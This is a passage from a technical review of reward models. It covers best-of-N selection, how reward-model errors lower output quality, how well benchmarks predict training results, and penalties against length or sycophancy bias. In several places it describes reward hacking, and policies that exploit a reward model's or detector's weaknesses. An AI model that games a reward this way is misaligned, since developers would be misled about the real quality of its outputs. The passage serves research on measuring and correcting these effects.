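The conclusions differ too. Huang and colleagues find that best-of-N is not optimal for average reward, and that a version that penalises outputs the base policy rarely writes is better in theory. The hard cases behind their result are rare outputs with very large rewards, which affect an average greatly but a win rate very little. When the true reward is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and best-of-N is close to optimal if N is well chosen. Sriraman and Block also point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the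 penalised version or needed fewer samples.

### Which errors turn quality down?

Gui and colleagues replace the single error rate with a curve of the average true quality of outputs at each score quantile. The quality of best-of-N is an average over this curve, weighted towards the highest scores. The share of long answers in the earlier section on best-of-N was weighted in the same way.

Adding one more sample changes the result only if the new output outscores the current winner. Quality then changes by the difference between the curve's values at the two scores, which typically lie within about the top 1/N of scores after N samples. Quality can therefore fall as N grows only if the curve turns down somewhere. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the quality of best-of-N does too, so it is safe to stop at the first N where another sample no longer helps.

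Whether the curve turns down depends on how well an extremely high score indicates quality. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point and an incorrect one is worth zero. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 for a correct answer and 10 for an incorrect one.

- **Normal errors.** With a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. The answer is almost certainly correct, and quality rises towards the maximum as N grows.
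- **Laplace errors.** Their density falls by the same factor for each extra point, so an error of 9 is 2.7 times as likely as one of 10 if the scale is 1. The ratio is the same at a score of 100. If half the base policy's answers are correct, best-of-N levels off at 73%.
- **Heavy-tailed errors.** For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ratio is 1.5 at a score of 10 and only 1.04 at a score of 100. An extreme score says almost nothing about quality, so best-of-N eventually does no better than a random pick.

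These results assume that quality has a fixed maximum and that the size of the error doesn't depend on quality. A better reward model delays the decline in quality that heavy-tailed errors cause but doesn't prevent it. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t errors with 2.5 degrees of freedom and a quality that ranged from −1.73 to 1.73. When the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, average quality peaked at N = 12 and had fallen by 0.50 at N = 512. At a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and had fallen by 0.30 at N = 512.

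Normally distributed errors can also lower the quality of the selected output if their spread depends on quality. As in the earlier example of unequal spread, the outputs with the most variable scores then get most of the highest scores. If the errors vary most among the worst outputs, best-of-N selects those outputs more often as N grows. This could happen with a reward model that scores good answers reliably but gives some bad ones very high scores.

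In the simulations of this case, with a reward model that ranked 83% of pairs correctly, quality rose until N = 32 and then fell by 0.60 between N = 32 and N = 512. At the lowest correlation, 0.5, quality peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94 by N = 512. No output had a quality above 1.73, so quality at N = 512 was below zero, the average for a randomly chosen output. When the errors varied most among the best outputs, quality was highest at N = 512, the largest N simulated.

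### Why a small defect stays hidden

Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except that it puts the worst 1% of outputs on top. It misranks only the pairs that contain exactly one of these outputs, so its accuracy is 98%. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever the pool contains any, which happens with probability

1 − 0.99^N

This probability is 5% at N = 5, 18% at N = 20, 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. As with the hidden biases in the section on best-of-N, a defect in the top fraction d of scores has little effect until N approaches 1/d. Such a defect adds about 2d to the error rate, so N·ε reaches 1 at about N = 1/(2d). The N·ε bound therefore stops being informative at roughly the N where a defect of this size could determine most selections.

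Testing best-of-N up to some N therefore can't establish what happens at larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that for any measured curve, there is another reward model that gives nearly the same results up to that N but loses its gains at larger N. A tiny share of that model's errors coming from a heavy-tailed distribution is enough to cause this. They recommend never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested.

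### A verifier that only says yes or no

With yes-or-no scores, best-of-N returns a random one of the accepted answers. Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers are correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. Of all answers, it accepts 18% that are correct and 8% that are incorrect. The share of correct answers among the accepted ones is

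0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%

This verifier ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one in 90% of pairs, counting each tie as half a correct ranking. Even so, best-of-5 returns a correct answer 54% of the time, best-of-10 does so 66% of the time, and the rate never exceeds 69% for any N. Drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain an accepted answer, but it doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct.

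The ceiling also depends on the difficulty of the problem. With the same verifier, it is 90% if half the base policy's answers are correct, 32% if 5% are, and 8% if 1% are, because the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 0.9/0.1 = 9. People tend to draw many samples when correct answers are rare, which is when even a small rate of wrong acceptances greatly lowers the ceiling.

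As in the earlier yes-or-no example, wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections. Reducing the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts to 5% raises the ceiling from 69% to 82%, while reducing the share of correct answers it rejects to 5% raises the ceiling only to 70%.

Wrong acceptances can also be common in practice. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that Qwen-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. A verifier of whole answers with the same error rates would have a ceiling of 26% on problems where the base policy is right 20% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because process reward models combine many step scores.

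### Sixty-five combinations of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues used public data from Frick and colleagues to check how often quality falls in practice. Each prompt had 32 answers from four language models. The five tasks were mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, short Python programs and following instructions. With 13 reward models, this gave 65 combinations of model and task.

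The tail statistic is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring ones minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the top four are correct less often than a random pick. This happened in six combinations, all on the Python task.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best N | Fall in correct answers from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
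| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a rise followed by a statistically clear fall. Four of the others did best at N = 1, so any selection made their results worse.

Rank accuracy, which measures how well a reward model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, was close to or below the 50% expected from random guessing in all six cases. So none of them is an example of a reward model with good accuracy but a hidden defect among its highest-scored answers. However, 32 answers per prompt are too few to detect a defect confined to the top 1% of scores.

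The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer, were more often valid Python, and more often came with documentation. The failures also depended on the policy. The four answers that Eurus-7B ranked highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

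Gui and colleagues then tested a cap on N. They split the prompts into two halves and computed the tail statistic on the first. If it was negative, they found the best N for the first half and applied it to the second; otherwise they kept N = 32. The cap raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations but by only 0.9 points over all 65. A softened best-of-N did almost as well. Choosing the cap requires answers whose correctness is known, so it is hard to use for open-ended writing.

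The 130 tests covered each combination in both directions, and the cap clearly helped in nine of them. The tail statistic predicted these nine with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen test where the cap helped looked riskier than a randomly chosen test where it didn't 98.3% of the time. Rank accuracy alone achieved an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could easily be chance. In these data, ordinary accuracy on the right task was nearly as good a warning as the tail statistic, though the tail statistic has the advantage of indicating which values of N are at risk.

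### Larger pools

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, their rank accuracies were 71% to 81%, and none produced a statistically clear fall in quality up to N = 256. At these error rates, the N·ε bound guarantees nothing by N = 6, so it was far too pessimistic here.

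Quality clearly fell in one case when they gave the reward models only the answers. With the Tulu-3 8B reward model, the share of correct answers to the competition problems peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 points at N = 256. The missing question doesn't seem to fully explain this, because quality didn't clearly fall when they kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder. Part of the problem was probably that they put the answer where the user's message normally goes. Rank accuracy had also dropped, from 74% to 58%.

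Yano and colleagues drew many more samples, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. For the four reward models with detailed results, overall accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192, where it was 3 to 6 percentage points higher than at N = 32. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, it rose from 33% to 39%.

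This average includes problems on which accuracy fell. On the subset where Yano and colleagues found reward hacking, accuracy with the same Skywork model was 16% at N = 256, 14% at N = 2,048 and 5% at N = 8,192. The size of the last drop is hard to interpret. At N = 8,192, most simulated draws include the pool's highest-scoring response, so the result for each problem depends largely on whether that response is correct. If the researchers identified reward hacking by low accuracy at the largest N, the drop is partly due to how they chose the subset.

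The scores suggest that accuracy should fall more often than it does. On 71% of the pairs, correct responses had the higher average score but incorrect responses had the larger variance. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually fall in all of these cases. It may not have fallen by N = 8,192 partly because the scores are often skewed. For the Llama-3-8B model on school mathematics, nearly all the reward models gave incorrect responses a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Very low scores increase the variance but never win a best-of-N selection, so judging by variance overestimates the risk that accuracy will fall.

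Yano and colleagues nevertheless built a stopping rule on the variance that does not require knowing the correct answers. While sampling, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the correct responses. If the other distribution is wider, the rule estimates the N at which incorrect responses catch up with correct ones and stops there, but never before 32 samples. With a planned N of 8,192, it drew 21% to 32% fewer samples. Overall accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary best-of-N for the three Skywork models and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth reward model. On the subset with reward hacking, the rule raised accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 5% to 9%, but stopping at N = 256 would have given 16%.

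## How well do reward benchmark scores predict the final outputs?

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well when the reward models differ widely in quality. They predict the results of reinforcement learning less well, and they are of little use for choosing among reward models that are already good. In one set of PPO runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 out of 100 produced about equally good policies. Another reward model scored 72.6, but the policy trained with it barely improved.

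### Benchmark formats

The simplest benchmarks pair one good answer with one bad answer for each prompt. RewardBench, the first widely used one, dates from 2024. Its successor, RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has one good answer and three bad ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, and the reward model has to score the good answer highest. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the original. Five categories of prompts test factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and keeping to the question. Prompts in a sixth category have several equally right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model loses points in this category if its scores differ more among the right answers than between right and wrong ones.

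PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 pairs of answers from different language models, each pair with a real user's vote. The second contains the pools described earlier, each with 32 answers from a single model. This second part measures how well a reward model separates right answers from wrong ones across a whole pool, which is close to what best-of-N requires. For most tasks, the researchers dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, so the score doesn't cover very hard or very easy prompts.

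Benchmark accuracies measured in different formats can't be converted directly. If a reward model ranks the good answer higher in 90% of pairs and its errors are independent, it ranks the good answer above three bad ones 0.9³ = 73% of the time. But all three comparisons involve the same good answer, and if the reward model scores that answer too low, it may rank several bad ones higher, so the errors fall on fewer prompts. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the reward model picks the good answer 78% of the time. Depending on how the errors are distributed, this figure can range from 70%, if no prompt has more than one error, to 90%, if every prompt with an error has three.

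Real scores show the same clustering. Each *RMGAP* prompt has four answers that differ in style and calls for one of them. The leading reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 70%. If its errors were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three alternatives 34% of the time. If its scores were normally distributed, it would do so 47% of the time. The measured rate is 49%, as mentioned in the first section.

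### Predicting best-of-N

The largest comparison of benchmark scores with best-of-N results covered 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues had each one choose from 16 answers per question by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The Pearson correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average test result was 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics prompts predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

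The reward models in this test varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The researchers also chose a fairly weak policy because stronger policies answered correctly so often that the choice among their 16 answers mattered much less.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a somewhat weaker relationship in a simulation. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they calculated

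(gain in true reward from optimising the proxy) / (gain in true reward from optimising the true reward itself)

A value of 1 means that using the proxy caused no loss in quality. The proxy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak. That seems too harsh for correlations of this size, but proxies with similar accuracy did give quite different results. With one of the ten as the true reward, quality hardly fell as N grew, whichever proxy selected the outputs. With another, quality fell for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar.

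### Predicting the results of training

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the Tulu policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones from the same family | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
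| Two from the same family, trained only on other preference data | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark clearly identified the three poor reward models. Among the nine good ones in the first row, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points with no visible effect on the trained policy.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-N results of all 17, but they were among the worst for training. This was true even though they and the Tulu policy both descend from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's family, instead of using the finished reward model.

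That advice is based on one policy and one alternative starting model. The published averages also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show whether quality fell later in training.

Of these studies, only that of Frick and colleagues used human votes to measure the results of training. They used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of generating new ones during training. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the better one, and an answer at a randomly chosen rank became the worse one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes.

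The trained models had ratings from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and the untrained model had a rating of 1178. The 44-point gap between the highest- and lowest-rated trained models means the higher-rated one wins about 56% of votes. Training with four of the nine reward models produced models rated slightly below the untrained one, but these differences are within the margin of error.

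Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its worst category of prompts instead of its average, possibly because a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any category. On questions with checkable answers, the best predictor was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate right from wrong answers. Mathematics was the most informative subject.

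The study also tested how closely a reward model's ranking of 20 language models agreed with human voters' ranking. This agreement had almost no relationship with the training results. A reward model can get such a ranking right on average while scoring many individual answers incorrectly, and training depends on the scores of individual answers.

The Arena results suggest that the reward model doesn't have to come from the policy's family. A reward model built on InternLM2-7B, a different family, produced a policy rated 1204, while Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B reward model produced one rated 1176. The family may matter less in this setup because the reward model scored only answers that the untrained policy had written. In PPO, it also has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing.

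### Few reward models and narrow ranges

The correlation between benchmark scores and training results depends heavily on which reward models a study includes, so the same experiment can support opposite conclusions about whether the benchmark predicts training well. For the 12 reward models in the first two rows of the PPO table, the published scores give a correlation of 0.88, which falls to −0.26 without the three poor models. For all 17 models, the correlation is 0.72, which falls to −0.72 without those three.

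This also helps explain why Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and human votes. They chose their nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so the differences in score between them were small and could easily reflect something other than quality.

With so few reward models, a single one can change the result. In the Arena experiment, average accuracy on the five tests with checkable answers correlates at 0.60 with the ratings. Leaving out Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model, lowers the correlation to 0.33.

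In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a reason before choosing between two answers. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the reward rose in both runs. But the policy's average test result rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

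Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the reasons that reward models give for their choices. A model might correctly choose a kind reply to an upset user but give the reply's bullet points as the reason. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with human reviews, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs for which a model makes the right choice and gives a matching reason. Across seven reward models, this score had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's average result, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. The contrast was similar on the two other benchmarks.

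Most of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. These six models all have accuracies between 73% and 76%, and the researchers trained four of them from the other two. Checking the reasons probably helps, but the evidence doesn't show that ordinary accuracy is nearly useless.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. Both answers in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets that user's needs. The paper compares the benchmark scores of six reward models with their results in best-of-16 and PPO, using a very small Qwen policy. The ordinary rank correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, and a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about a quarter of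 the time. The paper nevertheless describes the correlation as strong, and some measures that give more weight to the top ranks are high.

The table adds approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of reward models.

| Study and predictor | Use | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
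| Frick and colleagues, accuracy on votes | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because they are calculated as if the reward models were unrelated, and many share a starting model or training data. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of predictors, so the best one will look better than it is. The training results are compatible with anything from a very strong relationship to none, so much of the apparent disagreement between studies could be due to chance.

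However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference in how well accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N and training. Wen and colleagues used the same ten reward models for both, and accuracy predicted best-of-N results better. In the PPO table, the three best reward models for selection were among the worst for training. Training also depends on things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as how far apart the scores are, and it moves the policy away from the outputs used to measure accuracy.

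### Which answers and prompts make a benchmark predictive?

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 benchmark designs on the same 14 reward models. They used mathematics problems, so they could check whether an answer was really right. For each reward model, they drew 1,024 answers per problem and plotted the proxy reward and the true reward as N increased. They defined the degree of overoptimisation as

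(area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve)

This measure explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results, but calculating it requires over 500,000 generated answers, so the researchers looked for a benchmark that takes little computation and would predict it. The last column below gives r², the share of the variation in overoptimisation that the benchmark score explains, for a policy specialised in mathematics.

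| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
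| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The mathematics part of RewardBench uses the design in the first row. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments) and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could often distinguish right from wrong solutions by length or style without checking the mathematics. Using wrong answers from many models removes most of these shortcuts. Three versions of a single wrong answer add little, because they all contain the same mistake.

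The benchmark designs that best predict overoptimisation don't necessarily best predict the results of PPO training. The designs with the highest r² for overoptimisation required every right answer to outscore every wrong one. Averaging over all the pairs instead predicted overoptimisation slightly less well but PPO results better, with an r² of up to about 0.83 compared with 0.74. Kim and colleagues suggest that a steady signal matters more for PPO than a perfect ranking.

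Wen and colleagues found that benchmark design had smaller effects. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to at most 0.68 with best-of-N results and 0.69 with PPO results. When they accounted for the cost of labelling, extra answers gave no clear advantage for PPO. Taking the benchmark answers from the policy itself did not consistently help either, which is surprising because the reward model will have to score those answers.

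The quality of the answers mattered more. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the better answer in each pair was among the policy's top answers and the worse one was average. For best-of-N, accuracy on pairs of one average and one poor answer was a better predictor. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-quality answers, so errors in scoring those answers do more harm.

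The choice of benchmark prompts also affects the correlation. In the same simulation, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. For PPO, matching the subject made no consistent difference, but the correlation weakened as the researchers reworded more of the benchmark prompts. The high correlation in the Arena experiment may partly reflect a close match between prompts, because most of the training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 Arena conversations as the benchmark.

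Shortcuts can be difficult to avoid in specialised fields, as a psychotherapy benchmark shows. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has nearly 14,000 test items built from 118 counselling cases. Half are pairs, and half set one good reply against four bad ones. The good reply is always the counsellor's own from the case, and the bad ones come from language models told to make a subtle mistake, such as judging the client. Licensed practitioners preferred the intended reply in 86% to 94% of a sample of pairs, and the paper reports that benchmark scores correlate positively with the quality of best-of-N counselling. However, the good and bad replies have different authors, as in the least predictive mathematics design. The researchers removed replies of extreme length, which helps, but a reward model might still recognise the counsellor's style.

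### Who decides which outputs are better?

Every correlation depends on how the study measured the quality of the final outputs. Wen and colleagues used a reward model as the true reward, and their proxies differed from it mainly because some labels were randomly reversed. Random reversals don't reproduce the biases that real labellers share, such as a preference for confident answers. All ten reward models also started from the same Llama model. If that model is biased towards long answers, the true reward and the proxies may all have inherited the bias, and the simulation would count extra length as an improvement.

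In the mathematics study, Kim and colleagues measured overoptimisation twice, once with a strong reward model as the true reward and once with actual correctness. The r² values differed by at most 0.11, and the ranking of the designs hardly changed. A simulated true reward can therefore work well when the model that provides it is very good at the task. Nobody can make the same comparison with correct answers in creative writing or advice.

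AI judges have similar problems. In the R-Align experiments, the most successful reward model raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 61.7. The whole rise came from three tests of open-ended conversation, which rely on AI judges. Results fell slightly on all five tests of mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. The policy may have become better at conversation, but it may also have learned a style that both the reward model and the judges score highly. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and decided whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the fidelity score may partly measure similarity to Gemini.

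Ma and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs. But those pairs were easy to judge. People rated the better answers almost 5 out of 5 on average for meeting the user's needs, and the worse ones about 1.5. Agreement on such pairs is weak evidence that the judge can reliably score a trained policy's outputs, which may differ only slightly or exploit the judge's weaknesses. In Kim and colleagues' test on safety prompts, no benchmark had a statistically significant linear relationship with the outcome, and they attributed unstable results to their AI judge.

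Human votes avoid the circularity of AI judging AI, but people can share a reward model's biases too. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena ratings for style, the ratings' correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on checkable answers did not change. Part of the human votes' predictive power therefore seems to come from a shared preference for certain styles.

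### Using a benchmark score to choose a reward model

A low benchmark score is good evidence for rejecting a reward model. In the PPO experiment, every reward model that scored below 42 trained a worse policy than any of the nine good ones from the same family. For best-of-N, a large difference in score is also a good reason to prefer the higher-scoring model, if the benchmark covers the same kind of task.

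Small differences in benchmark score are much less informative. RewardBench 2 weights its six categories equally, although three of them have fewer than 200 prompts each. The choice of prompts alone therefore gives the overall score a standard error of a little over one point, and neighbouring reward models near the top of the published ranking often differ by less than that. Even a precisely measured lead of 10 points would not have shown which of the nine good reward models would train a better policy. A developer has to run short training experiments with the intended policy and prompts to choose among those models.

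The correlations in these studies also concern the quality of the outputs, not their length, their tone or the people they depict. A reward model with a length bias can still have high accuracy, as the first section showed, and its benchmark score would not reveal the bias.

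## What can be measured and corrected besides pairwise accuracy?

Developers can measure how best-of-N selection changes quality and any other attribute without training anything, if they have a large pool of outputs for each prompt, with a reward score and labels for each output. They can use the same data to find how large a penalty would keep an attribute from becoming more common. Some corrections have reduced length bias with little visible loss of quality, but in one experiment a length penalty made a policy's answers to factual questions less accurate.

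### One pool for every N

The developer draws K outputs for each prompt from the policy in use and ranks them by reward. Each output also gets a label for the attribute and, where possible, one for true quality.

Best-of-N on this pool means picking N of the K outputs at random and returning the one with the highest score. There are C(K, N) ways to pick them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The output ranked j from the bottom wins if it is among the N and the other N − 1 all come from the j − 1 outputs below it. Its chance of winning is therefore

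C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

The attribute's share among winners is the sum of the chances of winning for all outputs that have it. The winners' average quality is the sum of each output's quality times its chance of winning. One pool of K outputs is therefore enough to calculate both for every N up to K. Gui and colleagues calculated their curves this way, with tied outputs sharing their chances equally.

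In the following example, K is 8, and four of the outputs are long and four are correct.

| Rank from the bottom | Output | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | long, wrong | 12.5% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 7 | long, correct | 12.5% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 6 | short, correct | 12.5% | 17.9% | 14.3% | 0% |
| 5 | short, correct | 12.5% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 4 | long, correct | 12.5% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
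| 3 | short, wrong | 12.5% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | long, wrong | 12.5% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | short, wrong | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | **Long answers among winners** | 50% | 61% | 80% | 100% |
| | **Correct answers among winners** | 50% | 64% | 50% | 0% |

The reward model ranks the correct output higher in 12 of the 16 pairs with one correct and one wrong output, so its accuracy is 75%. In the same pool, quality peaks at a small N, and long answers are selected increasingly often as N grows.

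Curves from a single prompt are weak evidence, so the developer averages them over many prompts. The estimate is noisiest at N = K, where each prompt contributes only its top output. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a share there is at most 2.2 percentage points.

Labelling every output would be expensive, but most outputs are rarely selected when N is large. With K = 256 and N = 64, the selected output is among the 16 highest-scoring outputs 99% of the time. Labels for those 16 and for a random sample of the rest are enough to compare best-of-64 with the base policy.

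A pool of K outputs gives results only for N up to K, because you can't draw 300 different outputs from 256. Allowing repeats doesn't help, because the curve would level off at the quality of the pool's top-scoring output, whereas a real larger sample would contain new outputs with higher scores. Adding prompts reduces the noise at each N but doesn't extend the range.

Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of bad outputs that score above each level, which gives a hint about what happens at larger N. A curve that keeps getting steeper suggests roughly normal errors, so more samples should keep helping. A straight line suggests that quality will plateau, and a curve that flattens out suggests that it will eventually fall. The plot is weak evidence if few bad outputs score high enough to show the shape of the tail.

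### When the labels are wrong

A word count is exact, but for an attribute such as agreement with the user, developers need an AI judge or a trained classifier. Suppose this detector marks 90% of agreeing answers and, by mistake, 10% of the others. If these rates are the same at every reward score, then

measured share = 0.10 + 0.80 × true share

Because of the error, a true rise from 50% to 60% is measured as a rise from 50% to 58%. Dividing the measured change by 0.80 corrects it.

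Errors that vary with the score are more serious. If the detector wrongly marks 20% of the non-agreeing answers among the winners as agreeing, instead of 10%, the measured share rises to 55% while the true share stays at 50%. This can happen when the detector and the reward model depend on the same features, as with the CLIP-based face classifier in the image study. Checking some winners and some randomly chosen outputs by hand would show whether the detector's error rates differ between the two groups.

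### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues derived how much to subtract from the scores of outputs with an unwanted attribute. Ideal KL-penalised training multiplies the attribute's odds by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r) among outputs with and without it. If we subtract λ from the score of every output with the attribute, the factor becomes (m₁/m₀) · e^(−βλ). It equals 1, so that the attribute's share stays at its base value, when

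λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

If the result is negative, training already makes the attribute rarer, and the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies that don't raise the attribute's share, the penalty produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would otherwise reach. The penalty lowers the reward of all agreeing answers by the same amount, so training still favours the better answers among those that agree and among the corrections.

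When both kinds of output have normally distributed scores with equal spread, m₁/m₀ is e^(β·gap), so the penalty equals the reward gap. In the 55% example, the penalty is 0.178 standard deviations at every β. Subtracting it makes the two score distributions identical, so best-of-N also returns each kind at its base share for every N.

If the spreads σ₁ and σ₀ differ, the penalty becomes

λ = gap + β · (σ₁² − σ₀²) / 2

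With no gap in mean reward and standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.0, the required penalty is 0.26 at β = 2.5 and 1.05 at β = 10, so a penalty set for mild training would be too small for strong training. In best-of-N, too, no single penalty works at every N when the standard deviations differ. The developer can try different penalties on the fixed pool, reranking the outputs each time, until the share at the intended N returns to its base value.

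m₁ and m₀ are hard to estimate when β is large. With normally distributed scores, the average of e^(β·r) comes mainly from outputs about β standard deviations above the mean, and at β = 10 no realistic pool contains such outputs.

Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would also take substantial resources, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts while it falls on others. They tested neither version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

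Training against an imperfect detector can also leave part of the increase in agreement uncorrected. Suppose agreeing answers start at 50% and have a reward advantage of 0.178 standard deviations, so that training at β = 10 without a penalty would raise their share to 86%. With the detector described above, a penalty calculated from its labels keeps the share of answers marked as agreeing at 50%. The true share still rises to 69%, because agreeing answers that the detector misses are not penalized. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit such errors, especially since agreement is often implicit.

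An attribute penalty has no effect when the attribute belongs to the prompt, because every answer to that prompt loses the same amount. For prompts that name a demographic group, Demir and colleagues instead penalised differences between the answers to two prompts that differed only in the group named.

### When an attribute deserves no penalty

The penalty formula uses only scores and attribute labels, so it can't distinguish a bias from a real difference in quality. If long answers are better by 0.178 standard deviations and the reward model scores them correctly, the formula gives the same penalty of 0.178, and applying it would make the returned answers worse.

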